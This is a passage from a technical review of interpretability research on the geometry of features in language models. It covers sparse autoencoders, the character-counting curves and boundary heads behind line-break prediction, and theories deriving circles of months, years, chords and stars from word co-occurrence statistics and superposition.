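The last column shows that no constant offset takes both words from object to subject. But a single matrix can do this for every word by swapping the first two coordinates with the last two. The swap also preserves lengths and angles, so the words form a feature family even though they fail the offset test.

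Zhang and McCoy used this structure to build SAEs for simple sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with one latent for each combination of word and role. They calculated the latents from a much smaller set of shared word and role vectors instead of training each one separately. These SAEs explained an average of 96% of the variation in activations across six models, compared with 98% for ordinary SAEs. But Zhang and McCoy chose the roles in advance and used sentences with a fixed structure, so the result may not extend to contexts such as legal or mathematical text.

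Some activations look like simple sums. The blog post *tentatively found 600 monosemantic features in a small lm* gives the example of "w" in "Let w". The SAE rebuilt the activation as 4 times a latent for the letter plus 7 times a latent for a variable name after "Let", without using a separate latent for the combination.

Even if the model's activations are sums, an SAE may learn separate latents for common combinations, because using one latent for "the in mathematical text" incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using two, one for "the" and one for mathematical text. The hundred latents for "the" therefore don't show that the model has a hundred separate features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a way to look for shared parts by training a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. Finding such parts would support the view that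 the activations are sums, but wouldn't show that the context offset is the same for every word.

If separate latents always represented the word and its context, adding context would activate new latents without switching off the old ones. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this by adding up to five adjectives to a noun, as in "This is a yellow shovel." Typically, 20 to 60% of the latents active on the noun alone switched off, and the share rose with more adjectives.

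This is evidence against a simple sum of word and context latents, but not necessarily against a sum in the activations themselves. An SAE could replace a general latent with a more specific one while the underlying activation changes by a constant offset. Bolik and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the losses, because SAEs designed to prevent such replacements gave similar results. Adding an adjective also moves the noun to a later position, which could affect some latents.

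A direct test would compare the difference between two contexts across many words, then check whether an offset or a matrix fitted to some of the words works for the rest. Nobody appears to have published this test for the latents that Bricken and colleagues found.

Even a constant offset in the dictionary might not have a constant effect on the model's output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent from Gemma 2 2B's activations in different contexts and compared how the logits changed. The changes rarely lay along a single direction. They were more structured for latents linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, than for latents involved in copying or following a rule in the prompt. A latent that helps the model copy a word should affect different logits in different prompts, because the word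 to copy changes.

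## Counts and positions in text

Positions in a line of text could also form a feature family, because adding one character moves each position to the next. The clearest case of a model applying a fixed transformation to such a family comes from predicting when a new line starts. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced most of this computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025).

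Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of limited width. People can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only tokens, which don't come with character counts. Suppose lines can have up to 50 characters and the current line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line first. If the atomic number were 50 instead, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it brings the line to 46.

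To predict a line break, the model has to count the characters in the current line, work out the line width from earlier lines, find the space remaining and compare it with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and tested Haiku on it. By the third line, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

### Ten latents along a curve

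In a crosscoder with 10 million latents, the researchers found ten whose activity varies smoothly with the number of characters since the last line break. Each is active over a range of counts, and the ranges get wider further along the line. For most counts, two latents are active, and their relative strengths give a more precise position than either range alone. On the word "called" in the example, one active latent covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other covers 45 to 65.

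Gurnee and colleagues compare these latents to the curve detectors in image models, whose ranges also overlap. Covering a curve with many latents in this way is called tiling. Dictionaries of different sizes produced similar ranges, though some latents split by line width.

To see the curve, the researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components explain 95% of the variation among the 150 averages. The averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components. Activations rebuilt from the ten latents follow nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

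A linear probe can also predict the count from the activations, with an R² of 0.985. This can work even if the counts lie on a helix rather than a straight line, because one coordinate of a helix rises steadily and the probe can use that coordinate alone.

### Why a curve separates counts better

Suppose a model can distinguish neighbouring counts only if they are at least one unit apart. On a straight line with one-unit spacing, the first and last of 150 counts are 149 units apart. On a circle with the same spacing, no two counts are more than about 48 units apart. A curve that also bends in other dimensions can be even more compact.

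Compactness matters because transformers work poorly with activations of very different lengths. Their layers also rescale activations before using them, which makes distant points along one line harder to tell apart. At the other extreme, giving each count its own perpendicular direction would need 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues describe the six-dimensional curve as a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping counts distinct.

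Because of this compromise, the vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for more distant counts are partly opposite, and those for counts still further apart are slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing. They reproduced it by taking points on a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and finding the best approximation in five dimensions. This is equivalent to keeping only the largest terms of a Fourier series, which turns a narrow peak into a wider one with ripples on either side.

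### How the model builds the count

Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the counting. Early in a line, a typical counting head attends only to the last line break. After a certain number of tokens, it starts to spread its attention over recent tokens instead.

For example, one head in the first layer attends to the line break for about four tokens, while favouring counts of 5 to 20. After that, it favours a count of about 40, which it lowers if the recent tokens are short and raises if they are long. Other heads switch at different points in the line. The sum of the heads' outputs is curved, although each output lies close to a straight line. Estimates from five heads in the first layer match the true count with an R² of 0.93, and using eleven heads across the first two layers raises this to 0.97.

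This account helped the researchers find a way to disrupt the model's count. Some of the heads also attend to "@@", which appears in records of code changes and can mark a new starting point for a line. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the example about aluminum, the heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted the new line correctly.

Most of the 180 two-character sequences the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive ones mostly came from code, and many of them also drew the heads' attention. The "@@" result is good evidence for the counting mechanism because the researchers predicted it from what the heads do elsewhere.

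### Lining up the count with the width

The token for a line break carries a second curve, which represents the width of the line it ends. To find the remaining space, the model compares the current count with this width, using attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads.

An attention head uses one matrix to compute a query from the current token and another to compute a key from an earlier token, and it attends more when their inner product is larger. In a simplified version with circles, count i is at angle wi and width k is at angle wk. If the head first rotates the count by wε, the inner product is

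cos(w(k − i − ε)),

which is largest when k − i = ε, meaning that ε characters remain. With ε = 5, the head attends most strongly at count 45 in a 50-character line and at count 75 in an 80-character line. A single rotation therefore works for every width.

A straight-line representation can't produce an inner product that peaks near the end of a line of text. The inner product would be roughly the count multiplied by the width, which keeps rising as the count rises.

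The weights in Haiku fit the rotation account. Before the head applies its matrices, the directions for count i and width k are most similar when i = k, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. Afterwards, the directions are most similar when the count is slightly below the width, with a cosine similarity close to 1. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern. The exact cosine depends partly on how the query and key matrices are written, but the head's attention doesn't. The attention also peaks at a particular distance from the end of the line.

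One boundary head isn't enough. The first head that the researchers describe gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. Three heads in the same layer use different offsets, and each is most sensitive over a different range:

| Head | Characters remaining where its output varies most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 and 15 to 20 |
| 1 | 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 15 |

Each head's output is close to a straight line, but the outputs together form an evenly spaced curve for the remaining space. Two dimensions capture 92% of the curve's variation.

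### Comparing the space with the next word

Near the end of the network, the model estimates both the remaining space and the length of the next word. The vectors representing these estimates vary in nearly perpendicular directions with only moderate curvature, perhaps because the range is small. Their sum therefore works like a point on a graph, with remaining space on one axis and word length on the other. A straight boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

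The researchers found such a boundary using average activations and applied it to individual ones. It gave a higher score to a place that needed a line break than to one that didn't 91% of the time. Some errors occur because the model can't always predict the next word, and therefore its length.

### Changing the count inside the model

Several interventions show that Haiku uses these quantities. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace for the character count at one early layer, the model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break but changed little elsewhere. Removing the subspace for the remaining space had the same effect.

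They also changed the count in the aluminum example while leaving the text alone. If μ₄₂ is the average activation for a count of 42 and μ_c is the average for another count c, the new activation is

a* = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

The researchers made this change at three neighbouring early layers and adjusted the previous token to match. Changing only the six dimensions of the count subspace altered whether the model predicted a line break. A similar substitution for the remaining space also controlled the prediction.

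These experiments are strong evidence that the model uses the count and the remaining space, but they would work for any arrangement of the 150 averages, so they don't test the arrangement itself. The evidence for the rotation comes from the boundary heads' weights and attention. A more direct test would be to change a head's offset and see whether the model breaks lines earlier or later, but Gurnee and colleagues don't report one.

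### A shift with ends

A boundary head's score depends mainly on the difference between the width and the count, so adding one to both leaves it roughly unchanged. Similarly, the weights between rotated curve detectors depend mainly on the difference between their orientations.

However, the symmetry is less exact than for a circle. A line has a first character, and there is no position before it to shift back to, so the shifts don't form a group. The spacing is also uneven. The latents' ranges widen along the line, so the vectors for 130 and 135 should be more alike than those for 10 and 15. If one rigid map moved every count's vector to the next, the inner product of two vectors would depend only on the difference between their counts.

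Gurnee and colleagues tested how well a rotation approximates a shift along the curve by describing the curve with Fourier components, for which a shift is an exact rotation. These explained at most 10% less of the variation than the same number of principal components, which explain as much as any set of that size can. A rotation is therefore a good approximation, and the boundary heads need only enough accuracy to detect the end of a line.

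### Counting in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so tests on open models are important. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested how well open models predict line breaks in text wrapped at 150 characters. Gemma 2 9B correctly predicted 77.9% of the breaks and Pythia-410m 63.8%, but no version of GPT-2 exceeded 20%. The largest GPT-2 is bigger than Pythia-410m, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

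In the models that did well, the average activations formed smooth curves, and three principal components explained 94 to 98% of their variation. The position was easiest to read at layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 11 in Gemma 2 9B, later than in Haiku. The layers with the clearest curve aren't always the ones where the count subspace affects the output most. In Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a clear spiral only at layers 18 to 22, although the subspace had a stronger effect in layers 0 to 5.

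T-Tech found that the curve makes about one full turn every 155 characters in its three strongest models. I doubt this is a real period like the period of 10 in number representations, because it almost matches the line width in the experiment. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, also found a period of 155 in Llama 3.1 8B when they analysed counts up to 150. An ideal helix with this period explained 69% of the variation in activations for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when they extended the range to 300. The curve didn't make a second turn in those dimensions.

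Todd and colleagues also tested whether a more regular curve would improve the model. They trained a small set of extra weights to move the average activation for each count towards the ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. The model's average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task.

The improvement doesn't depend much on the helix. Training the counts towards evenly spaced points on a straight line reduced the error to 8.4, and training a probe's reading to match the count reduced it to 7.9. Copying only the three improved helix coordinates into the original model left the error at 12.9, so the training must also have changed something outside them. Removing the top three principal components raised the error at width 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, but removing the three directions that defined the ideal helix had little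 effect on lines of up to 150 characters.

The evidence for boundary heads in open models is stronger. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads in layer 18 became more active as the sentence approached its target length, each over a different part of the sentence.

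The same heads work when the model has to infer the length. In one experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of equal length and the start of a third. The researchers replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

The heads' keys for string length and queries for current position lie on similar curves, with the same ringing as in Haiku. For two of the three heads, a query matches a key best when the position is about equal to the length. The third head's match is skewed towards longer lengths, so it responds earlier. Probes built from the heads' outputs also respond near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, although Dunefsky and colleagues didn't intervene in those cases.

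### Brackets, indentation and magnitude

Other ordered quantities give less consistent results. In three open models, Bassi and Tomar (2026, *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*) studied several of these quantities, including the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row of a table and the order of magnitude of a number.

The table shows the best probe scores on new data, with the layer in brackets. Scores are accuracies, except for magnitude, which uses R². The last two columns describe the 20 latents that varied most with each quantity, first in Gemma 2 2B and then in Gemma 2 9B. A latent is selective if its peak is more than three times its average, and monotonic if its activity only rises or only falls as the quantity increases.

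| Quantity | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 4B | Selective | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.538 (2) | 0.525 (6) | 0.573 (2) | 15, 9 | 4, 5 |
| Indentation | 0.943 (12) | 0.947 (18) | 0.944 (24) | 7, 8 | 4, 4 |
| Table row | 0.746 (16) | 0.821 (22) | 0.803 (22) | 8, 10 | 2, 1 |
| Magnitude | 0.536 (16) | 0.549 (0) | 0.688 (2) | 12, 10 | 0, 0 |

The latents for bracket depth are the most orderly. At layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, one is active only at depth 0, another becomes steadily more active with depth, and a third peaks at the greatest depth. A single principal component explains over 90% of the variation among the average activations in the middle and late layers of all three models.

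Bracket depth is a much weaker case than the character count. The average activations at layer 8 are nearly identical for depths 2 to 10, so the main component mostly separates depth 0 from the rest. The probe was at least 99% accurate on its training data but only 53 to 57% accurate on new data, where guessing would give about 9%. Bassi and Tomar think the probe relied on which bracket characters occurred at each depth. They also suggest that bracket depth is simple because the model can determine it from the token itself, but the same opening bracket can appear at depth 2 or depth 7.

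For magnitude, the latents' activity rises and falls erratically, and average activations follow no clear order. This is better evidence against an orderly family than the absence of monotonic latents, because most latents in a tiling should peak at intermediate magnitudes and so not be monotonic. The result doesn't contradict the number helix in other models, since Bassi and Tomar measured only the order of magnitude of numbers in web text, not their exact values in sums.

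They also replaced the activation's components along the top three directions for each quantity with those from a token with a different value. This greatly reduced the probes' accuracy, while doing the same along random directions usually had almost no effect. The information is therefore concentrated in a few directions, but the experiment didn't test whether the models use it to predict text.

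To look for heads like those in Haiku, Bassi and Tomar measured how much each head's query matrix changes the distances between average activations. On a scale where 0 means the distances keep the same proportions, the highest score for indentation was 0.803 in Qwen3 4B and 0.331 in Gemma 2 9B. Qwen's high-scoring heads for indentation kept the levels roughly in order, but its high-scoring heads for magnitude did not. A pure rotation would score 0 because it preserves every distance, and the study didn't compare queries with keys, so the low scores in Gemma don't rule out heads that line up two curves.

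## Why word statistics produce these shapes

GPT-2 can't do calendar arithmetic, so its circles of days and months probably have another source. They may come from the training text, because people mention January near February more often than near July. Karkada and colleagues turned this idea into a theory that predicts the shape of a family of features from how often words occur together.

### From word counts to vectors

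Let Pᵢ be the share of a text's words that are word i, and let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a pair of nearby words (at most 16 words apart) consists of i and j. If the two words were unrelated, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence

M(i, j) = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

measures the departure from this. It is positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict and negative for those that do so less often.

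Word embeddings such as word2vec learn only from counts of this kind. Karkada and colleagues build on an earlier result that training these embeddings roughly amounts to finding vectors whose inner products match M. Each coordinate of the resulting embedding is an eigenvector of M times the square root of its eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. An embedding with few dimensions keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

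### How a cycle of words becomes circles

If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on how far apart they are, then M(i, j) = C(i − j). Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. It makes the table of month co-occurrences circulant. The inner-product test checks for the same structure in a model's vectors, but here it is a property of the text.

To find the eigenvectors for a cycle of n words, we can multiply M by the wave cos(2πkj/n), which goes through k full cycles over the n words. Writing j as i + d, row i of the result is

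Σ C(d) cos(2πk(i + d)/n) = cos(2πki/n) Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/n) − sin(2πki/n) Σ C(d) sin(2πkd/n),

where each sum runs over the separations d from 0 to n − 1. The last sum is zero, because C is the same for d steps forwards and d steps backwards while the sine changes sign. That leaves the original wave multiplied by

λₖ = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/n).

The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is the Fourier transform of C at k. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue, so the embedding gives word j the coordinates

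√(2λₖ/n) × (cos(2πkj/n), sin(2πkj/n)).

For each k, these coordinates put the words on a separate circle. The exceptions are k = 0, which gives every word the same coordinates, and k = n/2, where the sine is always zero.

The four seasons make a small example. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones, so that C = (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5). The eigenvalues are

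- λ₀ = 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 2
- λ₁ = 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1
- λ₂ = 1 − 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0
- λ₃ = 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1

The eigenvalues for k = 1 and k = 3 belong to the cosine and sine of a single circle, and the wave for k = 2 disappears. The embedding is:

| Season | Shared coordinate | Cosine coordinate | Sine coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Spring | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Summer | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
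| Autumn | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |

The inner product of winter and spring is 0.5 and that of winter and summer is 0, which matches C. Subtracting the mean removes the shared coordinate and leaves one circle.

Twelve months can form up to five circles, whose sizes depend on C. Karkada and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of months in Wikipedia text falls roughly exponentially with their distance in the calendar. This makes the slowest wave the strongest, so the largest circle has the months in calendar order. The next wave adds a smaller ripple, which bends the circle into a Pringle shape in a three-dimensional plot.

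### Years and states

Years do not wrap around, so the eigenvectors are still waves but no longer complete a whole number of cycles, and the curve stays open. From 1700 to 2020, the slowest wave mostly separates early years from late ones, and the next slowest separates the middle years from those at both ends. Together they produce a U shape similar to the one other researchers have found in how language models represent years.

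To test these predictions, Karkada and colleagues trained word embeddings on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and recorded activations from Gemma 2 2B. Months and years had approximately the predicted shapes in both. The curve for years in the word embeddings had kinks at the two world wars. Those years come up so often in Wikipedia that the symmetry fails, so under the theory we would expect a distortion there.

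The theory also explains how a linear probe can read a year from a curved arrangement. The probe can add up waves of different frequencies to approximate a straight line, and using more waves makes it more accurate.

For the 48 contiguous US states, the theory assumes that co-occurrence depends on distance on the map. The states are unevenly spaced, so the researchers had to calculate the eigenvectors numerically. The strongest ones vary slowly across the country. Similar patterns appeared in the word embeddings, in Gemma 2 2B and in EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns passages into vectors. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers left out the strongest pattern because it mainly identified states whose names have two tokens.

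Most of these comparisons are visual, but they are still informative for Gemma because the researchers estimated the decay of co-occurrence from Wikipedia, not from the model's activations. The simple version of the theory also assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia it has about as many negative as positive ones. As a result, the theory usually gets the overall size of a shape wrong, though it predicts the relative sizes of the waves well.

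### Deleting the pairs of months

The circle does not come only from how often months occur together. Karkada and colleagues set M to zero for every pair of months, as if months occurred together only by chance, and then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the deleted co-occurrences.

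The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Suppose each word i has a preferred time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once we know the time of year, averaging over the year gives

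P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K depends only on the time between the two words' seasons. The symmetry therefore extends to all seasonal words. The eigenvalues of the main seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of such words, while the deletion changes only 144 entries of M. With enough seasonal words, it barely affects the strongest eigenvectors, which are the ones that an embedding with limited dimensions keeps.

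A smaller experiment supports this explanation. With the pairs of months still deleted, the order of the months could be recovered from ten strongly seasonal words, but not from the number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season.

In an extension of the theory, words also have properties with two possible values, such as singular or plural. If these properties and the season affect co-occurrence independently, the eigenvectors for the season are perpendicular to those for the two-valued properties. An embedding can then contain a circle for the season and a constant offset for each two-valued property, so the same kind of statistics can produce both circles and word analogies.

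### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extended the theory to any finite group and to continuous groups such as rotations in three dimensions. If every transformation in the group leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, the embedding's coordinates are entries of the group's irreducible representations. These are the smallest blocks into which we can split any set of matrices that combine like the group's transformations. For a cycle, the blocks correspond to the waves in the derivation above, which is why cycles produce circles.

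The researchers rotated each predicted arrangement and the actual one to match as closely as possible, then compared them. The table shows the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors, and the same average with shuffled labels.

| Family | Source of vectors | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | Wikipedia counts | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Chords | Counts from Bach chorales | 0.98 | 0.40 |
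| Chords | ChordBERT, a small model of chord sequences | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Stars and constellations | Counts from four stargazing guides | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Stars and constellations | Mistral Large 2 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

In the co-occurrence table for the months of the year, the symmetry explains 87% of the variation. The symmetry is only approximate, because exact symmetry would make the main circle's two eigenvalues equal, and they are 2.17 and 1.59. The word "May" is usually a verb, and counting it only when it appears next to a number or another month raised the score from 0.90 to 0.96.

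The chords are the 12 major and 12 minor triads. Transposition moves every note by the same interval, while inversion mirrors the notes and turns major chords into minor ones. Together they form a group of 24 transformations. Unlike with calendar shifts, the order in which two of these transformations are applied can change the result. The theory predicts two circles of equal size in the same plane, one for major chords and one for minor.

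In the strongest plane, moving up one semitone turns a chord by 150 degrees. Moving up a fifth, which is seven semitones, turns it by 1,050 degrees, 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, and the chords form the circle of fifths that musicians use to describe harmony.

Transposition alone explains 83.0% of the variation in the chord table using 26 free values. Adding inversion reduces the number of free values to 19 and still explains 82.2%, which is good evidence that the music has the larger symmetry. Once the table has that symmetry, the shape of the embedding follows mathematically, so the cosine of 0.98 adds little evidence. The ChordBERT result is more informative because the theorem does not cover it, but Storan and colleagues chose the layer where the pattern was clearest.

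Berdnikov and Liokumovich first found a sphere in large language models' activations for stars and constellations. If the co-occurrence of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the coordinates should be spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. These come in groups of three, five, seven and so on, and the first group gives an ordinary sphere. Five of the seven models had components in roughly this order.

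To look for the same pattern in text, Storan and colleagues searched 24 old astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence clearly tracked position in the sky, so the agreement with the theory partly reflects how they chose the books. A much larger sample of Wikipedia showed almost no relationship. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text as the four books contain was enough to match Mistral's score. Mistral's training data could plausibly have included that much stargazing text, but the researchers did not examine it.

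### Circles in superposition

A second explanation is superposition. When a small network has to store more unrelated features than it has dimensions, it often arranges them as regular polygons. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, call this incidental interference, and contrast it with structural interference, where features share a subspace because they are related. A regular polygon therefore doesn't show that its features are related. Better evidence that weekdays or months are related is that they appear in calendar order in different models, since unrelated features could appear in any order.

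Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied features that do tend to occur together. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia and trained an autoencoder to compress and rebuild that list. If fⱼ is 1 when word j is present and 0 otherwise, the network's estimate for word i is

ReLU(|wᵢ|²fᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩fⱼ + bᵢ),

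where the sum covers all other words, bᵢ is a learned constant and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum is the interference from the other words. If the words are unrelated, interference is noise that the network has to filter out. But if "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, a positive inner product between them makes "December" useful evidence for "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

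The months formed a circle in this autoencoder, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. In a passage that mentions every month, the contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, because the months' vectors point in all directions around the circle. A linear decoder recovered which months were present with an R² of 0.98, so the ReLU was hardly necessary to separate them.

The circle also requires smaller weights. Filtering out interference takes a vector of length about one for each feature, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. Using the shared structure brings that total down to only the number of dimensions. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, therefore favours the circle.

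The circle disappears when the network has enough dimensions. In a simplified experiment with 12 features related in a cycle, Prieto and colleagues found that the features formed circles when the network had fewer than six dimensions and opposite pairs when it had six to ten. With twelve dimensions, every feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

### Telling the explanations apart

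Both accounts derive the circle from the same statistics, so finding a circle of months can't show which is right. They differ on what should happen to the circle as a model gets wider. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the inner products have to match the co-occurrences, so the circle remains however many dimensions the model has. In the autoencoder that Prieto and colleagues studied, the vectors only have to encode which words are present, and the circle is a way to save space, so it need not remain when there are more dimensions.

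Training language models of different widths on the same text, with and without weight decay, would test the two accounts directly. If the months' vectors became more perpendicular as width increased, that would support the superposition account, but if their inner products kept following the co-occurrences, that would support the first account. Neither paper reports this experiment.

The superposition account also requires several features to be active at once. This is natural for a list of all the words in a passage, but an activation at the word "March" mainly has to represent one month. Prieto and colleagues found a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they trained it to list every word that had appeared so far, which is close to the autoencoder's task. A more informative test would be to check whether the activations of an ordinary language model represent several months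 at once, and whether those months interfere as predicted.

In some models, neither account applies. Small networks learn circles for modular addition even when every pair of numbers appears only once, so the training data has no correlations that could produce the circles. Prieto and colleagues found something similar in a network that learned the relative directions of US cities. They call the coordinates in these networks value-coding features, because the model needs the values for a calculation. Keeping only the coordinates reduced accuracy on the city task from 97.9% to 93.2%, and removing them reduced it to 22.4%.

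One proposed way to distinguish the two kinds of structure is to check whether the structure matches how often the features are active together. This works for artificial tasks, but for the months of the year, calendar order predicts both which words occur together and which calculations are useful. Separating the explanations would require training text in which word co-occurrence and the useful calculations follow different orders.

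### Beyond word embeddings

The theorems in Karkada et al. and Storan et al. apply to word embeddings, but language models change a word's vector according to its context. When Karkada et al. gave Gemma 2 2B the word "May" alone, the word's position on the circle was distorted in every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded as the activation passed through the network, a correction the theory doesn't explain.

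Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, predicted how each token's average vector changes across layers. They measured the average attention from each type of token to each other type. Starting from the input embeddings, they then used these averages and the model's own MLP layers to make the predictions, which worked well in models from GPT-2 to Qwen3 14B and better than predictions based on co-occurrence.

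However, average attention and co-occurrence are strongly correlated. Adler and colleagues suggest that this is why word statistics affect the geometry of real models so much. They also found that early in training, replacing attention with its average did not change the loss of three Pythia models. The replacement began to affect the loss around the time the models learned to copy patterns from the prompt. Word statistics may therefore account for more of what a model learns early than of what it learns later.

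Word co-occurrence can't directly explain some families, such as the character-count curve in Claude, because no word in a text indicates how many characters the current line contains. A better explanation is that the curve lets the model fit many distinguishable counts into few dimensions.

A shape can also reflect statistics that the model doesn't use. For example, a model may have a month circle but not calculate with it, as Feucht and colleagues found for Llama. In the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, even words that the network reconstructed poorly formed meaningful clusters, because the network placed them near the words they usually occur with. An orderly arrangement is therefore weak evidence that a model represents each member well. A poorly reconstructed feature may still be useful, though, because a later layer may use it without recovering its value accurately, as Shi and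 colleagues point out.

Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how often each number appears overall. This removed any connection between a number and the surrounding text. The embeddings kept their Fourier peaks, but a linear classifier could no longer read a number's remainder from them. The frequencies of the numbers were therefore enough to produce the peaks but not to make the remainders readable, which depended on the numbers' contexts.

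## How families are found and tested

Researchers usually start with a family they already suspect, such as weekdays forming a circle or numbers following periodic waves, then collect the relevant activations and test for that shape. This finds only families that somebody has thought of, and some of the methods can themselves create the shape being tested for. Researchers can also search a model without labels and interpret the results afterwards, but many of the groups they find this way aren't families.

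### Starting from a guess

PCA is the simplest way to check a guess. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, filled templates such as "They are 40 years old" with different values and plotted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Ages, temperatures and colours each formed a smooth shape. PCA works here because it finds the directions of greatest variation, and only one part of the sentence varies. A clean plot from a template is therefore weak evidence that the shape stands out in ordinary text.

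PCA can also miss a concept that the model represents. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) studied how a model distinguishes short-term from long-term choices. PCA separated the two when they used different vocabulary, but not when the difference was only implied. A linear probe still separated the implied choices with 99.2% accuracy.

A probe needs labels and a target, such as points on a circle. It can detect weak signals, but with thousands of dimensions it can also fit meaningless labels. Distributed alignment search has a similar weakness because it trains a subspace to change the model's output. Other methods need more information in advance. Procrustes alignment needs matched pairs, and group crosscoders need a transformation that researchers can apply to the input.

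Fitting a curve assumes that the points between the data mean something. It can also make ordinary results look impressive. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted curves to letters and ages as well as weekdays and months, and found a correlation of 0.999 between distances along the activation curve and distances along the output curve. But if the 26 letters were unrelated points, all equally far apart, the length of a curve through them in alphabetical order would still be roughly proportional to the number of letters passed. The same would be true of a similar curve through the outputs, so the correlation would be close to 1 even without any alphabetical structure in the activations.

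Gupta and colleagues used a better check for weekdays. They found the shortest closed route through the seven days' average activations and confirmed that it visits the days in calendar order. There are 360 possible routes, so randomly arranged points would rarely pass.

### Comparing several shapes

Tiblias and colleagues developed supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) to compare how well different shapes fit the same activations, and used it to test calendar dates against a circle and other shapes. For each shape, a standard procedure turns the ideal distances between points into coordinates, and a regression finds the linear map that best predicts those coordinates from the activations. SMDS is therefore a linear probe whose target coordinates depend on the shape being tested.

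They measured the error on held-out activations with

S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²,

where W is the linear map, dᵢⱼ is the ideal distance between points i and j, and the sums cover all pairs. They tried seven shapes, including lines, semicircles, circles and separate clusters. The table shows −log S for the best shape in Llama 3.2 3B, so higher scores are better. For the last column, they shuffled the labels and fitted the same shape again.

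| Concept | Best shape | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar dates | Circle | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Season of a date | Clusters | 5.51 | 1.00 |
| Durations | Logarithmic line | 3.00 | 0.51 |
| Frequency of an event | Logarithmic line | 3.41 | 0.52 |
| Historical events | Semicircle | 1.97 | 0.72 |
| Clock times | Circle | 1.21 | 0.99 |

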